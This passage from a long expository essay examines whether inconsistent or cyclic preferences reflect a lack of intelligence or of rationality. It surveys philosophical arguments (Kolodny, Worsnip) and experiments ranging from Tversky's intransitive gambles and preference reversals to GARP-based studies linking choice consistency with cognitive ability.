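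Someone with incoherent attitudes might ask why she should care. Kiesewetter notes in *Review of Fitting Things Together* that if rationality is coherence, it remains an open question whether we have any reason to be rational. Niko Kolodny raised this doubt in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). He argued that when people feel pressure to make their attitudes coherent, the pressure comes from the reasons they think they have for particular attitudes. For example, a man who believes he ought to see a dentist but doesn't intend to go feels that he should make an appointment because of his tooth, and it would be strange for him to go in order to make his attitudes coherent.

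Kolodny later argued that when a person's attitudes clash, the person lacks sufficient reason for at least one of them. The man who thinks he is Napoleon should give up that belief because the evidence is against it, and doing so also makes him coherent. On this view, coherence is not a separate requirement. For Helen, this suggests asking which of her three preferences lacks sufficient reason. If Crete, Norway and Rome would be about equally good for her, she may have sufficient reason for each preference considered separately. Then she would not have to give up any of them, and it would be hard to say what she was doing wrong.

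Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023), in *Notes to Structural Rationality*, reply that Kolodny may be asking for too much. A defender of coherence doesn't have to find one reason that applies in every case, as long as there is always some reason to do each thing that coherence requires. For the man who thinks he is Napoleon, the reason is the evidence, and for the man with toothache, it is his tooth. But someone who uses this reply against Helen has to say what her reason is. The risk of losing money to a travel agent gives her a reason only if she is likely to meet such an agent and unlikely to stop dealing with him. The case against Helen is therefore much weaker than the case against contradictory beliefs.

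### Means and ends

One requirement of coherence, means-end coherence, is closely tied to success. It requires that if you intend an end, and believe that you must intend some means to achieve it, you also intend the means. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking. They would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing about it.

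The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates what someone has reason to intend from what fits her other attitudes, because having an end doesn't always mean you ought to take the means to it. A man who intends to poison his rival ought not to buy the poison, even if his plan requires it. Many philosophers say that rationality forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing a means is necessary and not intending the means. On this view, the poisoner can become coherent by dropping his plan.

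The third way out is to stop believing that the means are necessary, and critics object to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that a requirement that only forbids the combination treats all three ways of escaping it alike. A smoker could satisfy it by persuading himself that he can give up and still buy a packet a day. He would still be smoking, and although his attitudes would be coherent, he would have made them coherent by forming a belief without evidence, which is a different kind of failure.

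Means-end coherence concerns how attitudes fit together, so it belongs with the coherence standards. But people usually need it to reach their goals, so it also matters by correspondence standards. If Helen intended to remove a tumour, believed that she had to order a scan first, and didn't intend to order one, she would be incoherent and her patient would be in danger.

Means-end coherence isn't enough for success, because a person's beliefs about the means may be false. A surgeon in 1840 who wanted his patients to live, but didn't know he needed to wash his hands, could be perfectly means-end coherent and still infect them.

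Cyclic preferences don't by themselves violate this requirement. Helen can decide on Rome, believe that she must book a flight, and book it. If she then cancels and books Crete, she is still taking the means to what she intends at the time. Someone with cyclic preferences can therefore be fully skilled at finding and taking means to her ends, but she also needs to stick with one intention long enough to carry it out.

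### Verdicts on the surgeon

Everyone in these debates can accept that Helen is good at surgery. They disagree about whether her holiday preferences are faulty, and whether such a fault would count against her intelligence or only her rationality.

| Account | Is there anything wrong with her circle? | Does it count against her intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanovich | Yes, it makes her somewhat less rational | No |
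| Intelligence as instrumental competence | Only if she achieves less because of it | Only to that extent |
| Gigerenzer | Only if it causes trouble in her environment | No separate verdict |
| Economics | Yes, no utility function fits it | No, the fault is in her consistency |
| Biology | Only if it reduces her fitness | No separate verdict |
| Broome | Yes, whatever it costs her | No, the fault is in her rationality |
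| Worsnip | Yes, if seeing it clearly would dispose her to revise a preference | No, the fault is in her rationality |
| Kolodny | Only if she lacks good reason for one of the preferences | No separate verdict |

Only those who define intelligence as instrumental competence count her circular preferences against her intelligence, and only to the extent that those preferences keep her from reaching her goals. When she is choosing a holiday, they do so very little, far too little to support Foster's conclusion.

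### When the conflict is about how to live

Separating reaching goals from having consistent values looks easy when the choice is between holidays, because little is at stake. Suppose instead that Helen has circular preferences among three careers. She would rather have a part-time post that leaves time for her children than run a transplant unit. She would rather run the unit than build up a clinic in a poor country, because it would give her more status. But she would rather build up the clinic than work part-time, because she would save more lives.

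Arkes and colleagues argue that conflicting goals can make coherence impossible. They describe Daniel Merenstein, a doctor who explained the benefits and harms of the PSA test to a patient. The patient decided against the test and later died of a fast-growing prostate cancer. His family sued, and the court held Merenstein's residency programme liable for a million dollars. Merenstein eventually began recommending the test to all his male patients to avoid lawsuits, although the evidence was against routine screening. Arkes and colleagues say that he couldn't consistently both avoid being sued and do what was best for his patients.

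Merenstein's goals conflict, but that doesn't make his preferences inconsistent. He could rank being safe from lawsuits above following the evidence, or the other way round, and either ranking would be transitive. The axioms require him to settle how much each goal counts, but not to achieve both. His change of practice needn't be inconsistent either, because it followed new information about how a jury might treat him. Having several goals makes a person's preferences circular only if the weight they give each goal changes from one comparison to the next, as it does for Helen.

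Her circular preferences could now do her serious harm. Suppose each of the three careers takes six years to produce what she wants from it, and she loses her progress whenever she leaves. If she moves on every two years, after eighteen years she will have achieved none of the three. Had she spent six years on each in turn, she could have finished all of them. By Stanovich's definition, which emphasizes life goals, she would be seriously irrational, although her IQ would not have changed. Her score on Yudkowsky's measure would also fall, because she would end up in a state that she ranks below all three.

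Helen's circular preferences harm her only when they lead her to move, though. If she tosses a coin, takes the transplant unit and stays, she can run it as well as a colleague who always ranked it first, even if she sometimes wishes she had taken the part-time post.

Reaching goals is harder to separate from having consistent values when we judge Helen's life as a whole. A correspondence standard needs a measure of success, and Arkes and colleagues mention several, including wealth and happiness in marriage. A person can do well by one of these and badly by another. If Helen runs the unit, she has high standing but sees little of her children. An observer can say that her eighteen years of moving about went badly, since she achieved none of her three aims. But to compare running the unit with the part-time post, the observer would have to decide how much her children should count relative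 to her career, and Helen's own preferences about that are inconsistent.

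## Experiments on how inconsistent human choices are

Helen and the woman with the flats are invented examples, but step 3 of the objection is a claim about real people. Psychologists and economists began testing it in the 1950s. In a 1969 survey of the evidence, the psychologist Amos Tversky listed seven experiments that could have detected cycles in people's preferences. None had yet found a significant violation of transitivity.

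### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to find conditions in which people's choices reliably form cycles. He wasn't testing whether human preferences are transitive in general.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
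| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and take the bigger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same people to take e. Anyone who chose this way would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

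Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of choosing this way. In five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of a session they played one of the gambles they had chosen, and their winnings were their only pay.

Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that Tsetsos and colleagues later tested with job candidates. Tversky judged five of the violations statistically significant. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but a over e only 15 percent. In an interview, another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices,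 the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The spacing of the gambles affected how many students met Tversky's screening criterion. He tried three sets of gambles on 36 other students. Thirteen met the criterion with the original set, six when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

Tversky also asked 36 undergraduates to choose between imaginary college applicants, described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He told the students that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He then selected 15 of the students and designed new applicants for each one, based on the gap in ability that the student seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected if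 the students' usual choices were transitive. None of the students had noticed any cycles. One student, on seeing his own cycle, said he must have made a mistake. But when Tversky explained the rule behind it, the student called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices".

### Rankings that change from moment to moment

A person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who meets a student three times a week, always as close as possible to where the professor is teaching that day.

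| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

If the student repeatedly offers her two of the three places, she will choose the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Overall, her choices form a cycle, although her ranking on each day is consistent.

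Having a ranking at every moment still puts a limit on what her totals can be. If she prefers A to B 90 percent of the time and B to C 90 percent of the time, each preference fails 10 percent of the time, so both hold at least 80 percent of the time. Whenever both hold, she must also prefer A to C. If P(A, B) is the probability that she chooses A over B, then in general:

P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1

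Tversky's student with the 15 percent chose a over d nine times out of 20 and d over e 17 times out of 20. By the formula, he should have chosen a over e at least 9 + 17 − 20 = 6 times, but he did so only three times. However, the formula applies to his underlying probabilities, and counts from 20 choices can differ from those by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such limits together and found that someone with a ranking at every moment could show a discrepancy as large as his about a third of the time.

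Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Even that result could be due to chance, since Tversky had picked students who seemed prone to cycles. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already reported in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over twenty years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

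They then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, this time without screening anyone. Each student received $10 plus the result of one gamble they had chosen. There were three sets of gambles: Tversky's own with the prizes raised to 2007 values, a set in which every gamble paid $8.80 on average, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. The students chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each set.

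The 18 students were each tested on three sets, and two of the 54 tests showed significant violations. Chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5 percent threshold. But both came from the same student, and each had a p-value below 0.01, so that student may really have had cyclic preferences.

This method can miss cycles. A man might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on two days out of three, and reverse all three preferences on the third day. He would never have a ranking, but he would pass because his totals would match the professor's. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some model with intransitive preferences might also fit their data. Their results mean that changing rankings are enough to explain nearly everyone's choices, and that what looked like cycles may have been random variation.

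Other researchers still think some of the cycles are real. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambles and found that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways their model predicted. Changing rankings can produce a cycle in someone's totals, but they don't explain why it would run in the direction Tversky expected. *Risky decision making*, however, argues that the evidence for systematic cycles was not decisive, because people might have a mixture of transitive preferences and also make mistakes when they respond.

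The best recent evidence that people's choices can form cycles comes from lotteries like the following. Lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, lottery B pays $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C pays $3, $5 or $7, with equal chances. A has a five in nine chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and C has the same chance of paying more than A. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used pairs of lotteries designed on this principle. It found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after considering explanations based on random variation.

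Step 3 is therefore probably true, but only in a weak form. Some people sometimes have cyclic preferences, most clearly when an experimenter has designed the options to produce them. The options tend to be about equally good. Lotteries A, B and C all pay $5 on average, and the average payoffs of Tversky's best and worst gambles differ by 37 cents. By Yudkowsky's measure, Foster's conclusion follows only if a cycle includes every state, and these experiments give no evidence that anyone has such a cycle.

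### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Preference reversals are much easier to produce than cycles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students first chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately.

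| Experiment | Students | Stakes | Price requested | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Imaginary | Lowest selling price | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | Imaginary | Highest buying price | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 | Real | Lowest selling price | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The percentages are shares of all the pairs the students judged. If careless mistakes were the only cause, the last two columns should have been about equal. In the first experiment, 73 percent of the students priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe bet.

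In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. They tested each student alone, let him practise, and asked for every choice and price three times, reminding him of his first two answers before he gave the third. He then played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun the wheel to get an offer for each bet and bought the bet if the offer was at least as high as the student's price. A student who asked for more than a bet was worth to him risked missing a good offer, and one who asked for less risked selling too cheaply. Still, six of the 14 students put a higher price on the other bet every time they chose the safe one, and five more did so some of the time.

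To explain the reversals, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for everything else, but not by enough. This hardly matters for a 99 percent chance of $4, but it makes people greatly overvalue a 33 percent chance of $16. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. This inconsistency most resembles dependence on wording, since the bets stay the same while the question changes.

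The experimenter interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when he explained how he could use their answers as a money pump. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who had more experience with bets than most students.

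### An attempt to make the reversals vanish

These findings worried the economists David Grether and Charles Plott. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they wrote that, taken at face value, the data suggested that no principle of optimisation lies behind even the simplest human choices. This is close to Foster's objection. Grether and Plott said they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics.

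Grether and Plott suspected that subjects in earlier experiments had been confused, had too little money at stake, or didn't trust psychologists. They gave six pairs of bets to 44 students who received a flat payment and 46 who could win or lose money on their decisions. When students chose the safe bet, they reversed their preference by putting a higher price on the other bet 56 percent of the time in the flat-payment group and 70 percent of the time in the other. Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals survived all of Grether and Plott's changes to the method.

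Grether and James Cox had more success in 1996, using an auction in which the highest bidder bought the bet for the second-highest bid. People reversed their preferences in the first round, but after five rounds with immediate feedback, their bids generally agreed with their choices. Repeating the pricing task without other bidders didn't have the same effect.

A reversal might still involve a cycle. Suppose, as in the earlier lottery example, that a woman prefers ticket A to ticket B but prices A at $3 and B at $5. We can test for a cycle by offering her a choice between each ticket and $4. If both prices reflect her preferences, she will take B over $4 and $4 over A. Since she also prefers A to B, her preferences are cyclic. But if she takes $4 over B, she overpriced B, and her preferences are not cyclic.

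Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, used a test of this kind and found that only about a tenth of the reversals were cycles. The main cause was that people overpriced long shots. This makes Grether and Plott's worry look exaggerated. Someone who prices bets badly can still prefer more money to less and choose sensibly between two bets.

### One disease described in two ways

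In the best-known experiment on wording, published in 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that an unusual disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students chose between programmes with the same outcomes, but described by the number of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

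In this hypothetical choice, 72 percent of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22 percent of the second. Each student saw only one version, so the results can't show which students, if any, would have contradicted themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

The result has held up fairly well. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, as part of the Many Labs project. They found an effect in the same direction, but only a little over half as large.

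Its meaning is less certain. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions describe different outcomes and choosing differently between them isn't inconsistent. When he added the word "exactly", the effect disappeared. The psychologists who write the blog Data Colada had made a similar change in 2013 and still found a strong effect, so Mandel's reading may explain some people's answers but probably not all.

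### Testing a set of purchases

Few everyday choices involve gambles or imaginary diseases. To study ordinary spending, economists often infer a shopper's preferences by comparing what she bought with what else she could have bought.

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread. On her first trip, apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and she buys four apples and two loaves. On her second trip, apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and she buys two apples and four loaves.

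| | Cost of 4 apples and 2 loaves | Cost of 2 apples and 4 loaves | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trip: prices (2, 1) | 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = $10 | 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = $8 | 4 apples, 2 loaves |
| Second trip: prices (1, 2) | 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = $8 | 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = $10 | 2 apples, 4 loaves |

On the first trip she could have had the basket with more bread and kept $2, so she seems to prefer the one with more apples. On the second trip she could have had the basket with more apples and kept $2, so she seems to prefer the one with more bread. No utility function that increases with the amount of food fits both purchases.

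The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one across any number of purchases. For example, if a shopper buys basket x when she could afford y, and y when she could afford z, then she must not buy z when x would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when a utility function that increases with every good could explain them all.

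A shopper either passes GARP or fails it, and failing by a cent counts the same as failing by half her budget. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how badly she fails. To calculate it, we shrink all her budgets by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. At 90 percent, she has $9 on each trip, which is still more than the price of the $8 basket she rejected, so the contradiction remains. At 80 percent, she has exactly the price of the rejected basket. She may then like the two baskets equally, which removes the contradiction, so her CCEI is 0.8. Roughly, she could have satisfied her own preferences equally well with 20 percent less money. A shopper who passes GARP has a CCEI of 1.

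A high CCEI is good evidence that a shopper is consistent only if she could have made inconsistent choices at the prices she faced. If prices never changed and she had more to spend on each trip, she couldn't contradict herself even if she chose at random among the baskets in her budget. Researchers therefore often compare people's scores with those of simulated shoppers who buy at random.

GARP tests for cycles, but it treats all of a shopper's purchases as if she had made them at once. The woman in the example might have stopped liking apples between the two trips, or bought her usual food on one and food for a guest on the other. A low CCEI can therefore come from cyclic preferences, a change of taste or random variation.

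### What inconsistency costs people

We can also measure the shopper's inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. A trader who knew her habits and had both baskets in stock could buy the bread-heavy basket for $8 on the first trip and the apple-heavy one for $8 on the second. Each time, he could sell her the other basket, which she wanted, for $10. He would end up with the same stock and $4 more, which is 20 percent of the $20 she spent.

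Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced this measure in *The Money Pump Index* (2011) and applied it to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Most of the households violated GARP at least once, but a trader who knew their habits could typically have extracted only about 6 percent of what they spent on the purchases involved. After allowing for measurement error, the economists couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were maximising utility. Some violations may also have had ordinary causes, such as stocking up during a sale or a different family member doing the shopping. The 6 percent loss is also hypothetical, since supermarkets don't trade against their customers in this way.

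In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) took money from people whose prices contradicted their choices, using the same trades as the dealer in the lottery example. Three rounds were enough to eliminate the reversals. The subjects may have noticed only that setting high prices for long shots lost them money with this trader, without learning what the bets were worth. Either way, they stopped losing money, which people without goals would have had no reason to do.

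There is very little evidence that people lose money like this outside the laboratory. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found in their review that hardly anyone had looked for it. Their searches on money pumps and preference reversals covered two of the four kinds of inconsistency, cycles and dependence on how a question is asked. They looked for losses to a trader who exploits the inconsistency, but an inconsistent person can also lose money without meeting such a trader.

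One kind of inconsistency is a preference that reverses over time. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit. They could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit, which would have saved them about $600 on average over their membership. Some may have chosen the flat fee to push themselves to go, but DellaVigna and Malmendier thought it more likely that members had overestimated how often they would exercise. Someone who plans each evening to run the next morning, but prefers to sleep when morning comes, can avoid this loss by buying the pass if he expects to change his mind.

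## Whether more intelligent people choose more consistently

If inconsistent preferences were a failure of intelligence, we would expect more intelligent people to have fewer of them. Researchers usually test this by giving the same people a reasoning test and a series of choices, then calculating the correlation between their reasoning and consistency scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.

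### Dutch households and their wealth

The economists Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 people from a panel of Dutch households. Each person made 25 decisions about dividing points between a blue account and a red one. In one round, for example, someone might choose between 100 blue points, 50 red points, and mixtures such as 50 blue and 25 red. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account at random, and paid the person for the points they had put in that account in that round. These decisions resemble the shopper's choices between apples and bread, with points in place of food and a different exchange rate each time. Each person's choices can therefore be used to calculate a CCEI, the index that equals 1 when someone's choices pass GARP.

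Choi and colleagues' participants had an average CCEI of 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. Of the real participants, 22.8 percent never violated GARP, and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold economists often use for nearly consistent choices.

Household wealth was also 15 to 19 percent higher among people who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, a typical distance from the average score. In a 2010 draft, Choi and colleagues explained that they had compared households with similar incomes and used the score of whoever managed the household's money. They also reported that less educated participants wasted 2.6 percentage points more of their earnings through inconsistency than highly educated ones, which is about 12 percent of the gap between the average participant and a random chooser.

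Education is a poor measure of intelligence, but the Dutch data also include a more direct one, the cognitive reflection test, which is a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Drichoutis and Nayga (2018) note in *Economic rationality under cognitive load* that participants who scored higher on this test tended to be more consistent.

These results don't show why the link exists. Clever people might notice when one choice conflicts with another. But educated people have had more practice at reading graphs, and rich people at dividing money between investments. Choi and colleagues concluded that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that applies in many areas of life.

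### Crisps, juice and price lists

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), the economists Harbaugh, Krause and Berry used simpler choices that didn't require graphs. They offered children and university students small bags of crisps and boxes of juice. Each participant received 11 lists of three to seven bundles, such as two bags and three boxes, and circled a favourite on each list. The experimenters gave everyone time to reconsider, then picked one list and handed over the bundle the participant had circled on it.

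| Group | Number of people | Average number of GARP violations | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 31 | 4.3 | 26% |
| Eleven-year-olds | 42 | 2.1 | 62% |
| University students | 55 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Simulated random choosers | 10,000 | 8.3 | 2% |

Consistency improved greatly between the ages of seven and eleven, when children also get much better at reasoning. The students could certainly solve harder problems than the eleven-year-olds, but they were hardly more consistent. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a more demanding test might have shown a difference. The students may also have chosen less carefully because they cared less about crisps.

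The economists also had mathematics test scores for 37 of the eleven-year-olds. Children with better scores had slightly fewer violations, with a correlation of about 0.12. With so few children, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.

*Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency* (Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues, 2024) had far more participants, with 686 children and more than 2,200 adults, all living in Denmark. The researchers measured ability with the cognitive reflection test and a version of Raven's matrices, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and pick the missing piece. One of the children's questions on the reflection test was what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place. The right answer is "second", but many people want to answer "first".

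Willadsen and colleagues measured inconsistency with price lists. In a simplified example, each row offers a choice between a 50% chance of $100 and a certain amount, which rises from $20 in the first row to $60 in the last. A cautious person might take the gamble at first and switch to the certain amount at $40. If she then goes back to the gamble when the certain amount is $50, the researchers count her as inconsistent because she has switched more than once. She has chosen $40 over the gamble and the gamble over $50. Since she presumably prefers $50 to $40, her preferences appear to form a cycle.

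People who scored higher on either test were less likely to switch back and forth. This held for children choosing between gambles and between payments now and later, and for adults choosing between gambles. It is good evidence that higher scores and consistent choices are linked, at least on price lists. But people who struggle with numbers find some price lists hard to understand, which is why Willadsen and colleagues simplified the adults' list. Someone may switch back and forth because they misread a row, even if their preferences about money are consistent.

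### When "rationality" means solving puzzles

*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports a much closer connection. It describes a paper by the psychologist Timothy Bates in the journal *Intelligence*, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*. Bates analysed the test results of 1,570 people from a study of twins in Brisbane. He found that one general ability explained how well people did on tests of vocabulary, number and pattern, and on a test of rationality. Adding a separate factor for rationality didn't improve the explanation. He concluded that irrationality "is one of the best IQ tests available", rather than something IQ tests miss.

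However, Bates measured rationality with the cognitive reflection test. Its best-known question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. Answering such questions correctly doesn't depend on what people want, so the woman with the flats could get full marks despite her inconsistent preferences. Bates's result challenges Stanovich's view that IQ tests miss much of rational thinking, but it doesn't show whether intelligent people have consistent preferences.

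Other psychologists disagree with Bates even about puzzles. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) gave 331 people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence. They found a common ability behind only some of the rationality tests. Its correlation with general intelligence was 0.54, which is strong, but differences in intelligence still account for only about 29 percent of the differences in that ability. Part of the overlap came from people's ability to control their attention. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) found that the cognitive reflection test predicts many beliefs, preferences and judgements better than ordinary mathematics tests do. They think this is because it measures whether people stop and think, and they measured the same trait with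 questions that involve no mathematics.

### Consistency from simple rules

A person can also be consistent without thinking much. Suppose one of the Dutch participants always put everything in the red account. When she could have either 100 points in the blue account or 50 in the red, she would choose a half chance of 50 points over a half chance of 100. This is a bad choice whatever her attitude to risk, because the two accounts were equally likely to pay. Yet her choices fit a utility function that values only red points, so her CCEI would be a perfect 1.

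Harbaugh and colleagues came across a deliberate version of this when they first tried their experiment on economics lecturers and graduate students, who knew the theory and were anxious not to embarrass themselves. Most of them chose bundles at the extreme ends of the lists because they knew this would guarantee consistency. They admitted afterwards that getting the snacks they preferred had been a secondary concern. So the researchers had to recruit undergraduates who hadn't yet studied the theory.

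If a measure of consistency also penalises bad decisions, such as always choosing red, its correlation with intelligence may come from those decisions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* They gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 decisions like the Dutch ones and seven questions from Raven's matrices. Each extra right answer went with a rise of only 0.003 in the CCEI, which could easily be chance, but with a statistically significant rise of 0.013 on an index that also penalises choosing a plainly worse gamble. So the more intelligent customers were better at seeing which account paid more, but there was little sign that their choices were more consistent.

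Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, makes the same criticism of earlier research more generally, arguing that the positive correlations may come from properties unrelated to consistency. He ran an experiment that tested only for consistency, using the weak axiom of revealed preference. This axiom forbids choosing A when B is available and then choosing B when A is available. Less sophisticated participants often behaved consistently because they followed simple rules, while more sophisticated ones often randomised on purpose, which made them look inconsistent.

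An invented example shows how this could happen. Ben always takes the gamble with the biggest prize and ignores the chance of winning it. He prefers a 1 percent chance of $100 to a 90 percent chance of $90, although the first pays $1 on average and the second pays $81. Because he always follows this rule, he never violates the axiom. Ana works out the averages. When two gambles seem equally good to her, she tosses a coin, so her choice between them varies over many rounds. By Caliari's test she is less consistent than Ben, though she makes much more money.

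Ana is highly competent whether or not her coin tosses show that her preferences are inconsistent. We could argue that they don't, because she has a consistent ranking with a tie in it.

Not all simple rules produce consistent choices. In *Measurements of Rationality* (2017), people who accepted options that were good enough on every attribute did poorly on the cognitive reflection test, but their preferences were as transitive as those of people who weighed all the information. People who used only part of the information, looking at the most important attribute first, also did poorly on the test, but only 40 percent of them had transitive preferences. The two groups had similarly low scores, so their ways of choosing must have affected their consistency more than the ability that the test measures.

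### Making people think less clearly

Correlations between people don't show whether reasoning ability itself makes choices consistent. Drichoutis and Nayga tested this more directly by temporarily reducing people's capacity to reason. Before each task, they showed 178 students in Athens a number for four seconds. Half the students had to remember eight digits, and the others only one. The students could earn €9 for recalling the number after the task, which was doing arithmetic, clicking a button, or dividing points between two accounts as in the Dutch experiment.

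Students holding eight digits in mind did worse on the harder arithmetic, but their choices over 60 decisions about points were just as consistent as other students'. The test could detect inconsistency, since only two of 50,000 simulated random choosers had a CCEI above 0.95. The sample was also large enough to give Drichoutis and Nayga a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

They also describe an experiment in which Marco Castillo and colleagues tested some morning people in the evening and some evening people in the morning. These people reported being sleepier than those tested at their preferred time, but they obeyed GARP equally well.

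These experiments suggest that consistent choices don't require all of a person's reasoning capacity. They don't prove that intelligence makes no difference, because being busy or tired for an hour differs from having less ability. Busy people may also use simpler rules, such as splitting the points equally, and some of those rules guarantee consistency. Their choices would then be just as consistent but perhaps less suited to what they want.

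### Consistency and intelligence in a game

Even if consistency and intelligence are partly separate, both might help people get what they want. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) studied this in *Rationality and Cooperation*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 48 points each, and if both defect, they get 25 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12.

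The participants first answered 12 questions from Raven's matrices and made 25 decisions about dividing points. The economists measured consistency with a version of the CCEI that also penalises choosing plainly worse gambles. Consistency correlated only mildly with the Raven score. The economists then sorted participants into four groups by consistency, without telling them, and had them play within their group. The most consistent group cooperated more and earned more.

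To explain this, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues distinguished two kinds of mistake. Suppose a player plans to cooperate until her partner defects, and to defect from then on. If she defects when her partner has always cooperated, she has made an action error, because she failed to carry out her plan. If her partner defects and she doesn't realise that her plan now requires her to switch to defecting, she has made a transition error. People with more consistent choices made fewer action errors. More intelligent people mainly made fewer transition errors, as Eugenio Proto and colleagues had also found in an earlier experiment.

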